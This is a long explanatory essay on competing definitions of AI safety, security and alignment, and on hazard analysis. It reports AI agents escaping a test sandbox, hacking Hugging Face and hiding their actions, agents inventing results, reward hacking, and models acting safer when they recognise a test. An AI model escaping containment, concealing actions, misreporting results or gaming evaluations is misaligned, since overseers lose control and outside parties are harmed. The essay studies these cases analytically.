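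Rough says the British institute's main job is to test new AI models for harmful capabilities before and after release. It might test, for example, whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. This is a security matter under Habli's test of intent, because the person means to do harm, and a safety matter under Bloomfield and Rushby's test of direction, because the harm goes from the system out into the world. Whether it is a security matter under Lin and colleagues' definition depends largely on how the person gets the answer. He has attacked the model if he tricks it into ignoring its filter, but not if it simply answers him.

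The new name therefore suits only some of the institute's work, and it does not match usage elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which grew out of the same summit, counts preventing malicious use as part of safety, as Lin and colleagues point out. The same weapons test could come under "safety" in that report and "security" at the institute. Lin and colleagues also give the example of a medical AI that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because it is biased. The British government said its renamed institute would not focus on bias.

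Rough's briefing of October 2026 still calls AI safety "an emerging concept", because people continue to disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. She also describes an incident from that summer that is hard to classify as a matter of either safety or security. During an internal evaluation, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from their test environment, reached the internet, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. This was an accident and a safety failure for OpenAI, where nobody had intended it, but it was also a break-in at Hugging Face, whose defences had to work just as they would against a human attacker. The British government responded by announcing an "agentic AI incident response capability", which the magazine Computer Weekly likened to first responders for cyber-attacks.

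## Should AI safety be defined broadly or narrowly?

The term "AI safety" is used for many different aims, and people disagree about whether it should be. Some want one broad definition that covers discrimination and accidents as well as extinction. Others would reserve the term for a single danger or stop using it. This matters in practice because funders, conference organisers and ministers who want advice on AI safety must decide whose work counts.

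*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) applies philosophy's distinction between concepts and conceptions to AI. A concept is a general idea, such as justice, that people can share while it stays vague. A conception is a detailed account of that idea, and people who share the concept may hold rival conceptions. Someone can therefore reject one conception of AI safety, such as one that gives superhuman AI a grand place in human history, without rejecting AI safety.

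### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three conceptions of AI safety as a field of research:

- The Safety Conception: a project belongs to the field if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- The Catastrophic Conception: the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.
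- The Engineering Conception: the field is a branch of safety engineering, and a project belongs to it to the extent that it applies that discipline's methods to AI.

The two philosophers defend the Safety Conception. They suspect that many safety researchers would agree with it if asked but often speak and act as if a narrower conception were correct. For example, a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues defined machine-learning safety as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

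The Safety Conception is broad, but it leaves out some questions about power, such as whether a government may legitimately let a machine decide asylum claims. That question remains even if the machine harms nobody. Work on compensating victims, or on using AI to improve political representation, also falls outside the field unless it aims to reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, regardless of what people now mean by the term. In their view, a good concept should explain what unites the projects that everybody already counts as AI safety, and it should help to reduce the harm that AI causes.

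They argue that the Catastrophic Conception fails both. Much of the field's central work consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods are the same whether the harm is large or small. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. A field limited to catastrophe would also turn away people who know how to reduce lesser harms. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the one that added a claim about future systems would be doing "safety" research. Companies could also talk about distant dangers while resisting regulation.

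One worry about defining AI safety broadly is that the field would neglect the risk of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm more effectively than other work, but they suspect that it is not more effective.

This reply is more reassuring in theory than in practice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that ranks every project by its expected contribution to reducing harm, and no narrower community could beat it on that measure. But real funders have to guess at those contributions. They also point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, so a funder who wants evidence will tend to favour work on present harms. Someone worried about a danger with no track record might reasonably want a protected budget for it, much as a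 hospital reserves some beds for emergencies instead of filling them all with planned operations.

Their definition classifies research projects by aim, while the engineers' definition in Guide 51 sets out when a system is safe. A researcher could accept both.

### Does safety engineering leave out governance?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the Engineering Conception because it would exclude useful work that does not use engineering methods. Their examples include philosophical arguments about what an intelligent machine would pursue, and proposals for governing AI, such as licensing models based on the computing power used to train them.

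The objection about governance fails against system safety, the tradition that Leveson helped to found. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, quotes her list of what the discipline covers, which includes political processes, the attitudes of managers, the effects of the legal system on accident investigations, and "certification and licensing of critical employees and systems". Licensing AI models would be familiar to such engineers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves describe the environments that safety engineers study as sociotechnical, and the work they cite for the Engineering Conception, by Weidinger and colleagues, calls for a sociotechnical approach. Their objection therefore works only against purely technical engineering, which Leveson and Dobbe also reject.

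Dobbe's analysis of a Dutch scandal applies system safety broadly enough to treat a right of appeal as a safety measure. Authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud, and the Dutch data protection agency found that a system for classifying people by risk had played a part. Families fell into debt and lost their homes, and some people killed themselves. Dobbe argues that the designers should have modelled how a wrong classification would affect a family's finances and health. They could then have set constraints to prevent unjustified accusations, including proper legal protection for families who disputed the verdict.

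The objection is stronger for philosophy. According to some of the field's founding arguments, a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and machines with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources. Philosophers did not reach these conclusions with the methods of safety engineering, although one could call the work hazard identification because it describes a condition that designers should avoid. If the arguments count as engineering merely because they are meant to prevent harm, the Engineering Conception is no different from the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini foresee this problem, and their objection holds for conceptual work.

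Unlike the Safety Conception, however, system safety requires somebody to specify the system. Dobbe criticises the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 for defining safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". The report's definition of a system covers models and components such as content filters, but leaves out the people who use them. This makes it easy to overlook remedies such as training staff or banning a particular use. A definition of safety can therefore cover a broad range of harms while still defining the system too narrowly to include its users.

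Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because nobody can set safety goals without a context. His argument is a reason not to call a model safe in isolation. It leaves open whether a particular hospital could use the same model safely for a particular task, though he would often prefer a simpler tool in critical settings.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli trace how the meaning of safety has widened, but do not defend a definition of their own. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed in 2016 that the meanings of words for harm tend to expand. In the 1970s "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. The term later spread vertically, to milder cases such as a single or unintentional act, and horizontally, to different kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague or intimidating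 someone online.

They measure the spread starting from the engineers' definition of safety, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. They choose it because AI researchers already borrow many of the engineers' methods and its meaning is fairly clear.

Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of safety has spread horizontally, to systemic injustice and existential risk. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, the government listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. The vertical spread concerns health. Safety engineers have long dealt with trauma and with pilots overloaded by crowded displays. Researchers now also count anxiety, emotional dependence on a chatbot, and low mood after hours on social media as safety concerns. Fearnley and Habli don't call these effects trivial, and they attribute part of the change to concern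 for vulnerable people, who may be more affected than most by a system that adapts to each user.

Supporters of a broad definition say it makes people who manage risk more likely to consider a system's whole life and to notice how different harms interact. They say it also requires anyone who argues that a system is safe to specify which harms they have considered, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

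The drawbacks of a broad definition include quarrels between factions and an overloaded discipline. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague term also makes it easier for developers to present general improvements in a model's abilities as advances in safety, a practice called "safetywashing". Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the broadening is good or bad overall, but they ask people to state which meaning they are using.

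Fearnley and Habli's map is useful, but "creep" suggests a steady movement outwards from engineering, whereas Yampolskiy first used "AI safety" mainly for superintelligence and others later extended it to office robots and biased software. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are comparing safety in general with AI safety, as well as the past with the present. Extinction is also an awkward example of a new kind of harm, since engineers have always been concerned mainly with preventing deaths. The new harm is a future in which people survive but lose control of their affairs. Using "safety" broadly makes it more necessary for writers to specify which harm they mean, but doesn't ensure that they will.

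### The case for a broad meaning

Lazar and Nelson gave an influential argument for a broad definition in *AI safety on whose terms?*, which appeared before the Bletchley summit. They argued that the technical agenda then dominant in AI safety was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the present and potential dangers of advanced AI. In their view, people use unregulated digital technology to gain money and influence, damaging democracy, justice and human rights. They concluded that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too".

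Part of this argument should appeal even to someone who cares only about extinction. A company may know how to make its model safer and still release it early because a rival is about to release its own. An engineer who studies only the model will miss that danger. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, Lazar said the best hope of setting goals such as "safety" was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power (reported in Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

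Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented a formal argument for including more people, which he had developed with Simon Zhuang. It begins with a result about misaligned machines. Suppose a person cares about $L$ independent features of the world, so that her true utility is

$$U(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_L),$$

but the machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the machine will eventually bring about states that are arbitrarily bad for her, because it keeps sacrificing the missing features to improve the ones it measures.

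Hadfield-Menell then keeps the same mathematics but interprets each feature as mattering to a different person. Someone whose feature is missing ends up worse off than before, as well as going without the benefits. For example, if software plans delivery routes for speed and gives no weight to noise, it will send lorries past residents' windows at night whenever that saves a minute, and those who value quiet will lose the quiet they had.

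Workshop participants questioned how well this applies to real systems, where features are often correlated. For example, if quiet streets also have less traffic, faster routes might avoid disturbing anyone. The argument also concerns whose interests a system should consider, which is a separate question from what to call the field. Still, its reason to care about people whom designers overlook comes from a theory that researchers developed to explain dangerous AI.

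Nelson told the news site Semafor that foundational work on AI safety had always used a broad definition, and that Britain's institute had narrowed it to technical issues with future systems. Her account fairly describes the trust and safety teams at technology companies, but it doesn't fit the origin of the phrase "AI safety". It is also in some tension with the British government's list of safety properties, quoted by Fearnley and Habli, which included discrimination.

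Some critics of the industry are wary of a broad definition for another reason. Chen (2023) observed in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that Kamala Harris's speech calling for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk" still centred policy on "safe AI". The exclusions that Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept lend some support to this concern. A government that treats every question about AI as one of safety may neglect questions of legitimacy that have little to do with harm.

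### The case for a narrow one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks it is foolish to put every concern under one name. He told Albergotti (2024), for *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to lend fairly are different problems that need different names and different thinking. A bank can test its software on past loans and correct its mistakes, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction.

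Yudkowsky also said that most people who work on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk. He guessed that they were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to stop that work, but the article gives no evidence for this. People who study bias had an ordinary reason to want their work called safety, since governments were paying attention to whatever had that label.

Albergotti makes a more practical argument by asking readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm, also being responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. No single agency could do all that, but a broad field can be divided among several agencies. "Public health", for example, includes both clean water and vaccination without requiring the same staff to work on both.

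Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on existential risk, told Albergotti that people should talk about deepfakes when they mean deepfakes. ISO/IEC give standards committees much the same advice.

Others feared that a broad definition would make safety a partisan issue. An attendee at a March 2024 meeting of a White House advisory committee warned that conservatives might come to equate AI safety with "woke AI". Much of this came true. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of Britain's institute writes that opponents used this association to dismiss widely held worries, including unemployment and extinction. The essay also mentions later studies that found models biased against conservatives, so both parties could have cared about bias.

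A narrow meaning might have been attacked too. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told the AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng welcomed the speech in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* and criticized the narrow meaning, complaining that the Bletchley summit had wasted time on "science-fiction AI fears".

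Ng prefers the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety", which he thinks places the danger in the technology. He argues that AI is like a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe, and that what matters is how somebody uses it. An aeroplane is different, because a badly built one may crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. Ng's list of harms is still fairly broad, since he opposes many harmful uses of AI, including deepfake pornography, misinformation and addictive applications.

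Safety engineers would agree with Ng that context matters. But manufacturers have recalled laptops with overheating batteries, and AI models can have faults of this kind too. If a chatbot invents a drug dose when a nurse asks a sensible question, the fault is at least partly in the product. *Unsafe at Any AUC* (2026) warns against confusing safety with "responsible use". It gives the example of the American car industry, whose slogan before Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) was "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement". The slogan drew attention away from the ways that a car's design could hurt people. The term "responsible AI" need not have this effect, since Ng also holds developers responsible for what they build, but it makes blaming the user easier.

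The narrowest definition is also the most permissive. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, an essay that follows Yudkowsky, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad, human-like abilities. It counts an AGI as safe if the chance that deploying it kills over a billion people is at most 50%. By contrast, HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is once in 5,000 years. The essay treats the 50% figure as a milestone, arguing that anyone who could build a powerful AGI that met it would have solved most of the problem and could soon reduce the risk much further. Outsiders would be unlikely to guess this meaning of "safe", and the essay suggests dropping the label if it misleads people.

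In practice, leading developers have recently favoured a narrow meaning. Their "frontier safety frameworks" set out how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that these frameworks resemble security far more than safety. Meta does promise in its framework to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta itself decides what is acceptable.

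A broad definition suits conferences and funding programmes, where including too much does little harm. A law or a test needs a narrower definition, because someone has to be able to tell whether a system meets it. The separate name Yudkowsky wants need not stop others from using "safety", and the term "AI existential safety" already exists. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, combines the two approaches. It starts with a broad definition, the absence of harm to people or the environment, and adds that each sector needs its own thresholds for acceptable risk.

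### Habli's definition, clause by clause

Habli also starts with a broad definition, but his includes a threshold. He defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and explains each part.

| Words | What they settle | What they leave to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | The definition covers both single-purpose tools and general-purpose models | What an opaque model with a vague specification is supposed to do |
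| "the use of" | Safety depends on the setting, including equipment, people and politics | How much of the setting to examine |
| "caused by" | Indirect causes count, from data collection to the advice a doctor follows | How to trace a harm through a long chain of people and software |
| "harm" | Social, moral, political and financial harms count alongside physical and psychological ones | What to do when preventing one harm adds to another |
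| "risk" | Likelihood and severity both matter | How to estimate them when nobody knows how people will use the system |
| "unacceptable" | Some risk may remain | Unacceptable to whom, and given what else |
| "freedom from" | The claim comes with a degree of confidence, since certainty is rare | How much confidence is enough |

Suppose a hospital is short of radiologists and buys an AI tool to help read scans. Under Habli's definition, the shortage is part of the safety question, because tired doctors with long queues may accept the tool's advice without checking it. If a doctor misses a tumour that the tool also missed, the tool is one of the causes, even though the doctor made the final decision. The hospital also cannot prove the tool safe by showing that it has matched clinicians' average accuracy in the past. Habli warns that such figures may not apply to new situations.

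Habli's definition differs in two ways from that of Lin and colleagues, who define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions. Lin and colleagues set no threshold, so strictly speaking a system that did any unintended harm would not be safe. They also limit their definition to unintended harm. Habli's wording doesn't mention intent, so it would cover a terrorist's use of a chatbot. In his explanation, however, he treats malicious harm as a security event, which a reader who sees only the one-line definition could easily miss.

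Habli's definition also covers extinction. He complains of an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats", but none of his seven clauses excludes them. He and Yudkowsky could both accept the definition and still disagree about how likely extinction is.

Habli wants AI safety to be "both expansive and specific", covering many kinds of harm while keeping the specialist methods that engineers use for physical and psychological harm. This favours a broad definition, but the methods don't cover every harm that the definition includes. HSE can offer a limit for the yearly risk of death, whereas there is no comparable figure for how much misinformation a democracy should tolerate, and Habli doesn't propose one.

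He wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help decide what is acceptable. The Stanford workshop heard about a similar effort, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Valenzuela and Harding report that the resulting rules differed significantly from the company's. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. The participants were choosing how a chatbot should behave, which is easier than deciding how much danger to accept. The organisers also kept only the rules that enough people agreed on, so a minority that bore most of a risk could be outvoted under the same procedure.

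## Is an AI system safe if it does what its makers intend?

The Americans who voted on rules for a chatbot were deciding how it should behave, and training a model to follow such rules is a form of alignment. Many AI researchers treat success at alignment as roughly the same as safety. Engineers from older industries mostly do not, because a machine can do exactly what its makers want and still hurt somebody. AI laboratories mostly test the model, whereas safety engineers generally want to examine it together with the people, equipment and rules around it.

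### Changing lanes

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI developers have confused alignment with safety. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research institute that often criticises the industry. She wrote the paper in March 2023 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in June 2026.

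Khlaaf starts from the textbook definition of a system requirement, which expresses what a system should do to satisfy an intent or somebody's needs. Intents and needs are matters of human value, so she concludes that alignment with human values is one kind of system requirement. Safety is a separate matter, because a system can meet its specification perfectly and still harm its surroundings.

She illustrates this with two requirements for a driverless car:

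- System requirement: the car shall get into the appropriate lane for a turn that it has to make.
- Safety requirement: the car shall not cross a lane boundary if this would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Some arithmetic shows how the two can conflict. Suppose that another car is coming up in the next lane, 10 metres per second faster. To lose a speed difference $v$ at a steady deceleration $a$, its driver needs a gap of

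$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 2} = 25 \text{ metres},$$

before any allowance for reaction time. If the driverless car pulls out with only 15 metres to spare, it will be in the right lane for its turn, but the other driver must brake at about 3.3 metres per second squared. The car has done what its makers intended and broken its safety requirement.

To work out the safety requirement for a lane change, an engineer has to ask who else is on the road and how the manoeuvre might hurt them, because studying its purpose isn't enough. Even then, the requirement may be incomplete. Khlaaf's constraint covers only road users at legal speeds, and drivers often speed, so a careful engineer might add another constraint to cover those who do.

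Khlaaf argues that developers have been able to "abdicate safety" by equating it with a system meeting its intent. She does not accept alignment even as a subset of safety. She thinks a system with good values would still need a risk assessment and human oversight, because well-meant specifications also lead to harms that nobody examined. The Dutch benefits scandal supports her view, since the harm resulted from an effort to catch fraud, an aim most people share.

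An alignment researcher might reply that alignment already includes safety, because a car fully aligned with human values would leave the other driver enough room. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, shows the problem with defining alignment this broadly. An intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless somebody specifies the intention in advance, people can describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended, and "misaligned" comes to mean little more than "harmful".

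Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its developers would presumably have been delighted. If transformers later did severe damage to society, a test based on outcomes would classify the system as misaligned in retrospect, although nothing about it had changed. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges conduct by what people could have known at the time. A system can then be aligned with a target fixed beforehand and still cause an accident, or be misaligned and do no harm.

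Several aligned systems may also do harm together. Two shops might each use an agent that maximises the shop's profits as intended, and the agents might end up keeping prices high. Both shopkeepers would get what they wanted, but their customers would pay more. Großmann warns that alignment "does not generally compose", so checking the agents one at a time would miss this harm.

### When the system's own goals are the hazard

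Alignment researchers can accept all this and still object that they do more than write requirements. In conventional engineering, designers write a requirement and build a machine that, barring faults, carries it out. Machine-learning developers train a model on examples and rewards, then have to find out what it has learned. As Khlaaf herself writes, the design of such a model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". A developer with good intentions can therefore end up with a system that pursues something the developer did not intend.

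One agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same few targets for points instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking, like the cleaning robot's trick with its camera. It did no harm in a game, but an agent with access to real computers may do damage in the same way. A tendency to get round restrictions is a hazard by Khlaaf's own definition. Training it out of the agent would remove the hazard at its source, which is the step ISO/IEC tell designers to try first. For such agents, Khlaaf goes too far when she denies that alignment is any part of safety.

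There is now evidence of this tendency outside games. In *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, says that models increasingly break the rules that users give them, and that recent ones cheat, lie and scheme more than their predecessors. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, documented 44 incidents in which agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acted against their users' intentions. Some agents invented results or tried to hide what they had done. These incidents show that the hazard is real, but nobody can calculate a failure rate like the one for the reactor's shutdown system without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted.

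Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Nolan that people worry more about a model that pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. Conventional testing is poorly suited to detecting this because it relies on a product behaving the same way during an inspection as in use, as a worn brake pad does. Großmann cites an experiment in which models further trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. Models that recognise a test may therefore look safer than they are.

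Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who see AI as a "normal technology", are less worried about catastrophe. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine a robot sent to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They expect organisations to hand over important decisions only after a system has performed well on lesser ones. A bank or a hospital might well do this. They call deception by AI an important engineering problem. Their argument depends on early failures being small and contained.

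Some safety proposals do not rely on the system having good goals. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes three arguments a developer can make about a frontier model: that it is unable to cause the harm, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it is aligned and would not try. One earlier proposal, by Balesni and colleagues, conservatively assumes that the model is misaligned and makes no argument from alignment. Under this approach, a misaligned system could be acceptably safe as long as the controls hold. Safety-assurance researchers have criticised the way AI developers argue for safety, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the developers' work the separate name "alignment safety cases".

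*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to autonomous robots, starting from the observation that people have long lived with animals whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. It proposes two criteria for the safety mechanisms. They should make the robot's unpredictable functioning predictable and let people treat its introduction as a social experiment, since nobody can fully anticipate how society will receive it. The second criterion would be hard to meet for a system that thousands of firms adopt in the same month.

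### Two accounts of one break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called it a "misalignment incident". Großmann quotes a message in which one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but gave its reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it." Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend.

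Khlaaf called it the wrong story, telling an interviewer that OpenAI had neglected "very basic engineering practices" and that talk of a machine's intent was a convenient way to escape responsibility, in remarks published by the AI Now Institute. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, said that OpenAI had judged the model's intent once, at the start, when it should have reconsidered the agent's permissions each time the agent gained a new capability (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

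Both accounts can be correct. The break-in would probably not have happened if the agents had stopped when they noticed they were out of bounds, or if the test environment had contained them. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' guardrails for the test, as Nolan reports, so it was relying heavily on the environment. People don't always choose the account one would expect. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told The National (2026) that the public should react as it would to a chemical that had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood.

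The break-in is also evidence against the assumption that organisations can learn from early failures without much harm, because OpenAI was still testing when another company was harmed. Three years earlier, Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, had criticised many policy proposals for neglecting the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. Rules that apply only when a company sells a product would have come too late to prevent this harm.

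### The model and its surroundings

The safety of the July test depended on the test environment as well as the model, so examining the model alone could not have shown whether the test was safe. Dobbe makes this point more generally in his response to the *International AI Safety Report*. The report's 96 experts conceded that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Dobbe replies that a method that did so would make the model reliable, but that this would not be enough to make its use safe.

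His example of safety without reliability is the use of weather models in aviation. The models are often wrong, but flying remains safe because forecasters correct them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. His example of reliability without safety is facial recognition, which has become very accurate and can reliably single out people for persecution when malicious users intend it to.

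Dobbe also objects to the report's treatment of malfunctions as a source of "unintended" harm. He asks whose intentions count. A member of the public who asks a chatbot for advice can hardly detect a built-in fault, but once developers know about the fault, they can foresee the harm. Calling it unintended may shift the blame to the user. Dobbe calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term from research on people who take the blame when automated systems fail.

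Because there is no reliable method, he concludes that an organisation should either arrange its work so that a bad output does not lead to harm or reconsider using the model for that job. Adding another filter may help, but he sees repeated patching as a symptom of what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software is not limited by physical materials, so it can keep growing until nobody understands what it should do.

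Evaluators need other kinds of test to assess a system in use. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of evaluation, each adding more of the context, and uses misinformation as an example. The researchers all worked at Google DeepMind, so the argument for looking beyond the model also comes from within the industry.

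| Layer | What evaluators examine | For misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its training data, its filters and its outputs | How often the system produces false statements |
| Human interaction | People using the system for a real purpose | Whether users believe the statements, and whether labels on AI content help |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Whether trust in shared media falls, and whether fact-checkers can cope |

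Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Some harms appear only in the last layer. An effect too small to detect in any single user may matter across a population, and if millions of people use the same few models, their writing and ideas may become more alike.

Weidinger and colleagues then collected the safety evaluations they could find up to 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and human-interaction and systemic tests were rare. Three-quarters of the evaluations covered text, only four covered audio, and none covered video. Coverage was narrow even where tests were plentiful. Of the 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 60 covered only text. The figures for audio and video are probably out of date. The preference for capability tests has a more lasting cause, which is that a company can run them in its own laboratory before anyone has used the product.

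Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes what such tests can miss. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so during testing the tool could get credit for cases that a doctor had spotted first. The failure was exposed only when hospitals used the tool, but its cause was inside the model, and a better audit might have found it.

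Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier made the general claim more bluntly in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the model never sees the malicious web page behind the link. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so they recommend defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous sites.

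Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader's comment because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because the public loses much less from that than from a ban on generating emails.

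### Capabilities that travel with the model

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and that choosing among them takes skill. Cullen's position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the titles suggest. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that they are "not against model alignment", which has reduced harmful outputs and hinders casual wrongdoers.

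The phishing argument also fits a chatbot better than an agent, because a chatbot that writes one email has no information about the rest of the plot. An agent that finds the victims, writes to them and then uses their stolen passwords has information about most of the plot, so it could have good grounds to refuse. A determined criminal might respond by dividing the work among several agents, but that would take more effort, so training the model to refuse would still have helped.

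Safety work on the model itself matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. While the model stays on the developer's computers, staff can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a notable advantage of closed models and much easier than building safety into the model itself. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without this monitoring and train it further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer cannot recall the copies. A hospital's excellent procedures for using the model do not restrain a criminal who runs it on his own machine.

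Developers therefore need evidence about a model before they publish it, when no one yet knows all the contexts in which people will use it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest measuring marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. In 2024 they reported that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in making intimate images without consent. The finding on software flaws may no longer hold, because by July 2026 OpenAI's models could find and exploit an unknown flaw without human help. A developer who publishes a model of similar ability would have to repeat the assessment.

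HSE's example of a flammable liquid helps to reconcile the two sides. A supplier can measure the liquid's flammability once and print it on the drum for every site. A developer can likewise test a model for dangerous capabilities, which are hazards, but the risk depends on who has the model and what protects the people they might harm. The comparison is imperfect because people who download a model can make it more capable by adding tools or training it further, whereas buyers usually cannot make a liquid more flammable than its label says. A developer's tests before release may therefore underestimate the hazard.

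## Can hazard analysis be carried out on an AI system?

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could lead to harm. Engineers have several methods for it, and researchers have begun trying them on AI. These methods can produce useful results when the AI has a known job in a known place, such as drafting maintenance orders for a waterworks. They are much harder to apply to a model that its developer releases for any use, because nobody can describe in advance the rest of the system it will be part of.

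### Failure modes and fault trees

With the two older methods, engineers look for harm that begins with a broken part. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they take the parts one by one and work out what would follow if each failed. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, divide it into seven steps. For the pump that adds chlorine to a town's drinking water, the steps might go as follows, with scores invented for the example:

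1. List what the part has to do. The pump must feed chlorine at a set rate.
2. Identify the ways it could fail. It could stop, or it could feed too little.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10. A stopped pump leaves the water undisinfected, which scores 9.
4. Find the cause and score how often it occurs. A split diaphragm scores 3.
5. Work out how staff would notice, and score the difficulty. An alarm sounds when the pump stops, so this scores 2.
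6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, here 9 × 3 × 2 = 54.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

A pump that feeds slightly too little might score 7 × 4 × 8 = 224, because staff could miss the fault for days, so the engineers would deal with that first. The detection score has to be higher for faults that are harder to notice. Rismani and colleagues' summary reverses this, which would lead engineers to deal with the most obvious failures first. The engineers finish with a ranked list of failures and an action for each.

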